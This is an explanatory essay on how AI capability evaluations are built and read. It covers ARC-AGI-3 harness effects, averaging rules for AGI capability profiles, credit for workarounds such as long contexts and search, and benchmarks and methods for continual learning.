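ARC Prize concluded that neither perception nor the input format was holding frontier models back. Its evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. This shows that the format didn't make the game impossible, but the harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game, which may have helped it read the grid. The format could still make games harder for a model that has to read them unaided.

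### Changing the harness

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did so badly at these games. It found two likely causes in ARC Prize's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, although the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

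OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises older material to save space instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so the original score had underestimated what it could do.

OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the public games, which ARC Prize describes as materially easier. The 30.2% for Opus 5 is an official score, and ARC Prize uses only private games for those. The higher score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, despite the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

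OpenAI's result also changes how we should interpret the replays. GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had nearly answered, as a player might if it lost its reasoning after every move. The harness may therefore have caused part of the problem, but OpenAI did not publish a rerun of GPT-5.5 that would test this. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's mistakes less well, because Opus held on to its wrong theories.

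ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on 3 September. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each reply.

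| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is about 36 points, and the better result cost roughly $17,000 instead of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest.

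Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness, possibly because it then had to think in its visible replies, which it could keep. If so, the scores in the Standard column reflect both how well Astra learns games and how well it writes notes to itself.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its score of 62.7% in the other harness is therefore poor evidence that it can't learn an unfamiliar game. Frontier models now tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve, and brute-force methods still do.

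A harness can also inflate a score. ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Another, with as much human knowledge built in as possible, is listed at 95.3% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. But adding tools does not guarantee a good result. OpenClaw, a harness that offered memory and the ability to run code, is listed at only 5.2% on the same leaderboard.

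The evaluator can detect this kind of inflation by trying the harness on games the harness's designers have never seen. The Duke team prepared its harness using the games ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize then tried it on the other public games. On one called BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness, and ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to new games.

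The 97.1% on TR87 complicates that conclusion. The Decoder called TR87 a known game, but it was not one of the three that the Duke team had used, so the harness seems to have transferred to one new game but not to another. The model therefore deserves more credit for the 97.1% than if the researchers had prepared for that game.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Researchers disagree about which of Astra's two scores should count. ARC Prize originally allowed no harness on its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who designed software for it, and to compare every company's model under the same conditions. It also argued that a future AGI wouldn't need task-specific help.

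After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reported. He accepts general settings that are available to any customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Companies may then use different settings, which makes comparisons less equal, but Chollet considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

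Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the other components. Testing the model alone would also give little information about how the product behaves in use. The researchers add that the human brain has different modules too, and nobody insists on testing one in isolation.

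They acknowledge that this approach makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Under DeepMind's rule of identical conditions, the Provider Adapter harness seems fairer than the Standard one for comparing models with people. Human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning imposes a limit they didn't have. But the same rule excludes a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. The testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

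The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Under similar conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Testing only the finished system makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, because the evaluator can't see what each component contributes. When components can be switched on and off, evaluators should test the system both ways and publish both results. Comparing the two columns for Astra, for example, shows how much its success depends on keeping its reasoning.

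### Seeing and reasoning

A fair test can still mislead if the evaluator blames the wrong ability for a low score. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, people choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that AI models do worse than most people on this kind of puzzle when they receive it as images. When the models receive text descriptions of the same puzzles, the best ones score 15 to 40 points higher and outperform most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models have more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them.

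This is probably right, but whoever writes the description may also do some of the reasoning. Someone who writes "two black circles, then three" has already decided that the number of circles matters and their exact position doesn't. An evaluator could check by asking the model to describe the image before solving the puzzle. If the model describes the shapes wrongly and then reasons correctly from its own description, the weakness is in seeing. If the description is accurate but the answer is still wrong, the weakness is more likely to be in reasoning. Giving people the text version too would show how much easier the description makes the puzzle.

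Khoja and Hiscott also mention an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models' scores dropped sharply. People would barely notice the difference in size. The rule is the same at either size, so a model that can find it in the small version should have the reasoning needed for the large one.

Besides vision, limited attention or working memory could also explain the failure. If every cell becomes a 3 × 3 block, a 10 × 10 grid grows from 100 cells to 900, so a model that reads the grid as text has nine times as much to keep track of. To separate these explanations, the evaluator could keep the puzzle at its original size and add irrelevant text until it is as long as the enlarged version. A similar drop in the score would suggest that length was the problem.

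Khoja and Hiscott summarise other people's tests and give few details, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

Banwait tried to separate perception from planning on a harder level of ls20. With screenshots alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its actions without winning. After a briefing on what the objects were and how the game worked, it won in six actions. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model had failed at perception, not planning. The win does suggest that the model could plan. But the briefing also included the rules, which players are supposed to discover, so the model may at first have seen the screen correctly but failed to work out what the objects did.

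Another of Banwait's results suggests a smaller role for perception. Sarbloh can give its model an automatic description of the geometry of each frame, such as which areas are connected. On the public games, its average efficiency score was 59.4% without this description and 63.5% with it. These were single runs, but most of Sarbloh's success evidently did not depend on the description.

If poor vision caused a low reasoning score, the system still has a gap, but it is in vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, compared with an average of 88.9% for people. A company using GPT-5 to analyse written contracts could reasonably ignore that weakness, but it would matter a good deal for reading engineering drawings.

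### When the ability is missing

If people can solve the items and the system still fails after the evaluator has tried other formats and better settings, a missing ability is the most likely explanation. The evaluator should then write new items that require little besides that ability. Failure on several kinds of new task is much stronger evidence than repeated failure on the original test.

The diagnosis is more convincing if the way the system works also explains the failure. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is an example. Khoja and Hiscott explain that models like it stop learning after training and start afresh in every session. Rewording a question about yesterday's conversation can't help if the system has kept nothing from it.

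Evaluators should be just as careful when a gap appears to close. ARC Prize suspects that models have trained on material similar to its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Anthropic finished developing Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Opus 5's training could have included similar games.

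Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, although the Witness results can't show what training data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's higher ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly true.

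Astra's near-perfect score comes from turn-based games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says such games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. To find out whether the improvement extends beyond these games, evaluators would need to test Astra on tasks with changing rules or no clear way to win.

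## Summarising the domains as a profile and a score

After checking the gaps, the evaluator can summarise the results in a capability profile, with or without a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues published a profile and a total for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 2025. The scores below, each out of ten, come from the third version of their paper.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
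| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds; most of images; half of combining the two |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented answers; some fluency |
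| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; spatial scanning; parts of perception and drawing |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Word sounds; rhythm; music; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Graders judged the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other people might score them differently. A total of 100% would mean high proficiency in everything on the list, which is more than a university degree implies. Without a human baseline, we can't tell from the 57% how far GPT-5 was from a typical person.

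Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026, although stronger ones had since come out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also takes its AI scores from their table.

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, because GPT-4 could not handle images or sound. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, so someone whose main complaint was that GPT-4 made things up when they used it to look up facts would have learned little from the rise in the total.

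The domain scores are summaries too. GPT-5's six points for auditory processing consist of four for recognising speech and two for the quality of its own voice. None are for musical ability, so the score is encouraging for a company that wants to transcribe meetings but not for a music teacher.

### Averages that penalise a missing ability

The 57% is an ordinary average, in which full marks for mathematics make up for a zero in memory storage. Fourati (2025) objects to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arguing that human abilities depend on one another and that a system that completely lacks an essential one shouldn't get a high score for generality, however good it is at the rest.

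He uses the *generalized mean*, the family of averages with which Zhou and colleagues combined a model's chances of meeting several demands:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, each from 0 to 1. The result is the ordinary average (arithmetic mean) when p is 1, the geometric mean when p is 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. The lower p is, the less a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

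GPT-5's scores, in the order of the table, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. Their product is zero, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product, is also zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, that score would be 0.1 and the arithmetic mean would rise to 58%. The product would be about 0.00073, so the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 49%.

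Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too generous, and finds that the strictest averages reduce real but uneven progress to almost nothing. His *coherence-based measure* is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

C = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp

He reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. His GPT-5 figure uses an earlier version of the profile, which totals 58%. The table below applies each rule to the 57% profile, first as published and then with the extra point for storage.

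| Rule | Storage at 0 | Storage at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 37% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |
| Coherence-based measure | 23% | 48% |

One point in one domain more than doubles the coherence-based measure. Fourati also simulated an improved model, labelled "GPT-6?", by raising GPT-5's storage score to 30%. He takes the large increase in the measure as a sign that modest progress on the weakest ability can bring disproportionate gains. But on the 57% profile, the first ten percentage points of storage raise the measure by about 25 points, and the next twenty raise it by only about six. The formula produces this pattern, and a system that remembers a tenth of what it should is probably not twice as capable as one that remembers nothing.

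The formula also can't handle zeros when p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. With the 57% profile, the geometric mean would be 15%, or 31% if each zero were replaced with one thousandth, even though no memory test could distinguish between those two replacement values. The coherence-based measure is much less sensitive to the choice, giving 23% with one millionth and 22% with a true zero.

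### Is a stricter average better?

Hendrycks and colleagues provide some support for a stricter average. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they call memory storage perhaps the most significant *bottleneck*, meaning a missing ability that holds back a whole task however strong the other abilities are. An arithmetic mean doesn't capture this limit, because it could still give a car with a failed fuel pump a score of 90%.

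However, an ability can be a bottleneck for one task and irrelevant to another. Suppose a deaf adult scored zero for auditory processing and full marks in the other nine domains. The arithmetic mean would be 90%, the geometric mean zero, and the coherence-based measure less than 40%. Nobody would say this person lacks general intelligence. Scoring zero for memory storage instead would arguably be much more serious, but the generalized mean would be the same.

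Fourati supports his measure by comparing its results with scores on other benchmarks. Depending on the version, GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to its 24% on his measure than to its 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning benchmark, which is close to its 7% on his measure. This is weak support, because easier puzzles would have brought GPT-5's puzzle score closer to 58% without any change in the model.

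He also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, coding, mathematics and similar skills, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67%. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model remembers earlier sessions, the ability on which a zero brought down GPT-5's result, so the two scores do not show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as capable as GPT-5. Fourati warns that such a figure can represent progress towards AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

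Averaging within a domain raises the same difficulty. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is a weighted arithmetic mean of its scores on five narrower abilities. Fourati uses a geometric mean with the same weights and gets 19%, because GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to unstated rules, an ability worth only one point in a hundred. A geometric mean can therefore make a failure on one small group of tasks look like a general weakness in reasoning.

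### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable choices. If each domain's weight were allowed to vary from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could range from 44% to 71%.

The weights are also less equal than they look. Visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points together, but eight of the ten points for working memory also involve sounds, images or both, as do several of the speed tasks. GPT-5 therefore lost points in three domains because of its trouble with sound. An evaluator who considers sound unimportant would have to adjust all three.

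Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that some abilities are more central to intelligence than others and should count for more. He calculates each domain's weight as

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

where g is based on how strongly the ability is related to the general factor in people, and s on a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it. Both are shares that add up to 1 across the ten domains. The number λ (lambda) decides how much the human data count relative to the judgement, and he suggests values from 0.6 to 0.9. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

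These weights raise GPT-5's total to 64%. This is odd, because Reynolds's main complaint about equal weights is that they understate the importance of a complete lack of memory storage, yet his own weights reduce the penalty for it from ten points to seven. This is partly because CHC treats storage and retrieval as a single ability, so he divides one ability's weight between them.

A deeper problem with taking weights from human data is that the data describes how abilities vary together among people, nearly all of whom can form lasting memories. We therefore can't use this data to estimate how much a mind loses when it has no memory storage at all. Reynolds acknowledges that correlations are a poor substitute for experiments, and would revise the weights once researchers can weaken one ability of an AI system at a time and measure the effect on the others.

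Changing the weights can't fully resolve his complaint. In a weighted average, a zero in one domain lowers the total by that domain's weight, so a system without memory storage could still score 93%. Anyone who thinks such a system should not count as generally intelligent needs to set a minimum score for each domain, as in DeepMind's rule about the median.

Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight total next to a range of totals for different values of λ. He regards a difference of more than ten points as a sign of an uneven profile, and one of less than five as harmless. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly asks evaluators to disclose their weights and their rule for combining scores. The domains come from research on human intelligence, but the people designing a test for AI choose the weights and the rule, so the reputation of CHC is not evidence that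 those choices are good.

### Long contexts and search engines

A system can also do well in a domain through *compensation*, which means using a strong ability or an outside tool to make up for a weak ability. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss two cases.

Some systems use a very long *context window* (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in place of memory of earlier sessions. Rereading the whole record takes a lot of computation. If a project adds 10,000 tokens a day and the model rereads everything once a day, then after 20 days it has read 2.1 million tokens to keep track of 200,000. A very long text can also overload the model's attention, and eventually the record no longer fits.

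In the other, the model uses a search tool to look things up, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that RAG hides two weaknesses. The model still can't recall its own knowledge accurately, and it has no private memory that grows with experience. A search tool can include a user's documents, but it can't find the unrecorded things a human assistant learns from working with the same manager for a year.

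If evaluators counted both workarounds as complete solutions, GPT-5 would gain ten points for storage and four for avoiding invented answers. Its total would rise from 57% to 71%, and its geometric mean from zero to about 65%. Whether to count workarounds therefore matters more than most disputes about weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't count workarounds, because they want to know whether the system has the abilities of an educated adult. They warn that mistaking a workaround for the real ability leads people to misjudge how close AGI is. They still give credit for what a long context window does directly. GPT-5 got full marks for reading, partly because it could follow long documents.

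The opposing view is that a system has the ability that matters if it does the job. People keep diaries and look things up, and an employer rarely minds whether an assistant remembered an appointment or checked a calendar. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind lean towards this view when they define abilities by results and test the whole system with its built-in tools. If a product answers questions about last month's meetings correctly, a zero for memory would mislead someone deciding whether to buy it.

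Reynolds looks for a position between these views. He would test the system with all its aids, then with damaged ones (for example, with 30% of a search database missing or corrupted), and finally with none. In his invented example, two systems both answer 80% of questions correctly with their aids. One drops to 45% and then to 20%, so its score depended almost entirely on them. The other drops to 70% and then to 65%, so the aids were extending an ability it already had. Roughly, he accepts a loss of less than 20 percentage points at each step and treats an initial loss of more than 30 as a sign that the aids were hiding a weakness.

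For memory storage, he would teach the system new facts and procedures, then test it without aids in fresh sessions 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days later. If it answered 80% of the questions correctly straight after the lesson and 60%, 40% and 40% in the later tests, it would have retained 75%, 50% and 50% of what it learned, or 58% on average. This would be more informative than a grader's impression that the system remembers a little.

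Removing the aid is a good way to find out what the model can do alone, but a less convincing test of how it will perform in use. A very short-sighted person does badly on a reading test without glasses, but nobody concludes that the person can't read, because the glasses are nearly always there. If a system scores 90% with aids that are nearly always available and 45% without them, Reynolds would still credit it with only 45%.

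In practice, it seems more useful to ask when the workaround will fail. A long context window might work on the first day of a project and fail in the fourth week, so the evaluator should test the system several times over the course of the project. If the system uses a search tool, the evaluator should include some questions whose answers are not in the database, to see whether the system reports that it can't find the answer. A workaround that passes these tests deserves credit for the use tested, though it doesn't improve the model's own memory.

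### Error bars and what to publish

The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no error bars. Suppose that each domain score has a standard error of one point and that the errors are independent. The standard error of the total is then

√(10 × 1²) ≈ 3.2 points

Two standard errors either side of 57% give a range of about 51% to 63%. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is far too large to be explained by grading error, but the difference between the earlier version's 58% and the later version's 57% is negligible. But if one grader is too strict in every domain, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out, and the total could be ten points too low. Several people should therefore grade the same answers independently, and the evaluator should publish how much they disagree.

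Errors in the weakest domains matter far more with stricter averages. If a grader is unsure whether to give zero or one point for storage, the choice moves the arithmetic mean from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean from zero to 49%. Anyone who uses a strict average therefore needs especially accurate measurements of the abilities the system barely has.

One response to uncertain grading is to use fewer grades, which is adequate for a rough total but poor for finding gaps. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses five domains based on CHC and scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1. If we round GPT-5's ten scores to the nearest of these values, its total is 60%, close to the unrounded 57%. But reasoning at 0.7 and speed at 0.3 both become 0.5, so the profile no longer shows the large difference between them.

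Hendrycks and colleagues advise publishing the profile with the total score. Evaluators who do this should also give, for each domain, the scores for the narrower abilities, the margin of error, and the aids the system had. For GPT-5's memory, an evaluator might report that the model scored 0 out of 10 for storage, and that feeding earlier conversations back to it was not counted as remembering. A reader could then disregard the zero when planning a two-hour task, but would know to test the workaround before starting a two-month project.

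## Using gaps to choose research

A developer whose model has a profile like GPT-5's still has to decide which gap to work on first. The gap with the lowest score isn't always the best choice, because the decision also depends on how many tasks each gap blocks, how fast it is already closing, and what kind of advance would close it.

Blocked tasks are hard to count because one task may need several missing abilities. Suppose a system fails 100 tasks, of which 30 need only better vision, 10 need only better memory, and 60 need both. Vision contributes to 90 of the failures and memory to 70, but improving vision alone would fix only 30 tasks, and improving memory alone only 10. Improving both would fix all 100, so a developer who judged each project separately would underestimate the value of doing both.

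If scores in a domain already rise with every release, an extra team may bring the improvement forward by only a few months. A gap that hasn't narrowed may deserve the funding instead, even if it blocks fewer tasks, as long as someone has an idea of how to close it.

### Ordinary engineering or a breakthrough

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott sorted GPT-5's gaps by the size of the advance they expected each to need. *Business-as-usual* engineering means steady improvement with known methods. A *standard breakthrough* is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A *paradigm shift* reshapes the whole field, as pretrained transformers (the basis of today's language models) did. Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, needed a standard breakthrough, and that business-as-usual engineering would probably close the other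 gaps. They did not expect any gap to require a paradigm shift.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance expected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of the SPACE benchmark, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%; people averaged 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| Intuitive physics | On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance | Ordinary engineering |
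| Hallucination | On SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions; Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often | Ordinary engineering |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

The case for visual reasoning is that scores rose by 27 points in the 15 months between the two models. At that rate, the remaining 18 points would take about ten months. A trend based on two models is rough, but it is some evidence that existing methods work.

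If Anthropic's models invent far fewer answers than OpenAI's, somebody already knows how to reduce hallucination. But a model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often, so the evaluator should count correct answers as well.

Intuitive physics is the least convincing entry. Scores on IntPhys 2 are close to chance, so there is no trend to extend, and researchers such as Yann LeCun have argued that this ability may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to raise these scores along with everything else. They may be right, but the IntPhys 2 results don't support that expectation.

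Khoja and Hiscott also warn that a large gap is not necessarily hard to close. Models from Sesame AI, a start-up that makes voice companions, were well ahead of the leading companies' models in 2025. They infer that the leading companies may have given sound a low priority, in which case better training data and known techniques could close much of the gap.

### The forecast and the position in late 2026

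Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring at least 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These figures imply that if no such model is out by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance of one in the next two years. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja said newer models had made him more confident.

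A model can't reach 95% without at least five of the ten points for long-term memory storage, so the forecast depends largely on progress in continual learning. It also assumes that graders will still not count notes and search tools as memory.

There is no newer official total to compare with the forecast, so we have to look at the separate gaps, and the evidence on them is patchy. GPT-5 got no credit for adapting to unstated rules, but GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly with one of its two harnesses, which suggests that this is no longer such a weakness. Vision may have improved too, since Gemini 3.1 Pro played a game far better from images than from a table of numbers in Banwait's small test. But a table of numbers is less helpful than the written descriptions that helped earlier models with visual puzzles.

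The figures for intuitive physics and hallucination come from models that companies have since replaced, so a developer should rerun both tests before paying for research on either gap. Continual learning has had much more attention, and several groups published tests of it in 2026.

### What continual learning requires

Training adjusts a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Companies freeze the weights before release, so nothing a user says changes them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up information from earlier chats in a separate database.

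Memory is only part of what AI systems lack. The blog post *Continual Learning* distinguishes between storing experiences and learning from them, using the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A database would solve that problem. But if half the plants died, the robot would also need to work out that it had overwatered them and apply the lesson to plants it had never seen.

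Patel (2025) considers this the main obstacle to AI that can do ordinary jobs. He spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which he hosts, and rated the results five out of ten on simple tasks such as tidying transcripts. His human editors began with less knowledge but improved by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. A model starts to give good suggestions once he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but loses what it learned when the session ends.

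Patel compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next. Much of what a player learns can't be put into words. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032.

In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that an inability to learn on the job is what limits AI systems in most useful work, and he thinks it blocks fewer tasks than Patel believes. AI systems in mid-2025 did worse at software engineering than people given three hours, and he thought this was usually because the systems got confused or performed poorly as agents. He also thought developers had easier problems to solve before continual learning.

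### Longer contexts and better notes

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks developers can get the same result as continual learning by continuing to scale up existing systems. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a problem researchers find irresistible whether or not they need to solve it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that a long context and good external memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

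The amount of text is less of an obstacle than it was. An assistant that accumulates 10,000 tokens a day has 2.5 million after 250 working days, about a year, and several companies offer context windows of one to two million. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold per year. The longest windows have grown much more slowly, since Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take about two million tokens. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

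A model may still be unable to learn enough from that text. A contributor to the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a learner can't reach an explanation it is unable to consider, however much evidence it reads. Lambert's view implies that models can already consider a wide enough range of explanations, or that scaling will enable them to.

An evaluator can measure how much a system gains from experience by comparing it with a copy that starts afresh on every problem. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. The database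 changes halfway through, so the system has to recognise which of its earlier discoveries no longer apply.

The measure of learning is

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward with past experience, r₀ is the average reward without it, and r_max is the highest possible average. If a system earns 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of a maximum of 100, its gain is 15/60, or 25%. A strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, however high its reward.

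The best gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. A memory system called ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than specialised memory systems. One exception was a system called Mem0, which matched the plain history's gain with GPT-5.4 (20.2% against 20.1%) but earned less reward.

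These results partly support Lambert, since the simplest method did best. But the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet, so the results don't suggest that a more powerful model learns more from its context. The systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues tested sequences of tens of problems, which are much shorter than a year in a job, and did not test methods that update the weights.

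*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October by the CLE Team, tests newer models on more realistic work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one job. In one sequence, an engineer maintains a computer chip, and the later assignments require fixes found in the first. A system must pass each assignment to reach the next. With feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences.

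The low completion rate is weaker evidence of a learning problem than it looks, because even a system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete only 24% of the sequences (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones it reached. These rates don't show that it was learning either, because the tasks it continued with were probably the easier ones. The CLE Team says that isolating the benefit of knowledge carried between tasks would take a separate comparison, in which the system's memory is reset before each task.

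The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. A developer could therefore improve such a system considerably by changing only the software outside the model. However, the main results of both benchmarks lack a human baseline, so they show room for improvement but not the size of any gap with human ability.

### Updating the weights

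Changing the weights after release would come closer to what people do, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers measure it by testing a model on earlier tasks after it has learned later ones:

BWT = average of (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning the task)

BWT stands for *backward transfer*, and the average covers every task except the last. Suppose a model learns three tasks, and by the end its accuracy has fallen from 70% to 50% on the first and from 60% to 55% on the second. Its backward transfer is (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5 points.

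*Transformer* describes several ways to limit the damage. Developers can mix old training material with the new, or freeze the original model and train small additional layers, a method called low-rank adaptation. This works for modest changes but not for large new skills. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens. Its Nested Learning design combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

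HOPE has at most 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's count. Google's benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model forget a little less. People still have to prepare its data, whereas an employee works out what to learn from a messy day at work.

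*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that no single method did best. The model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, improved finance scores by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that improvement after the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous behaviour, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting points.

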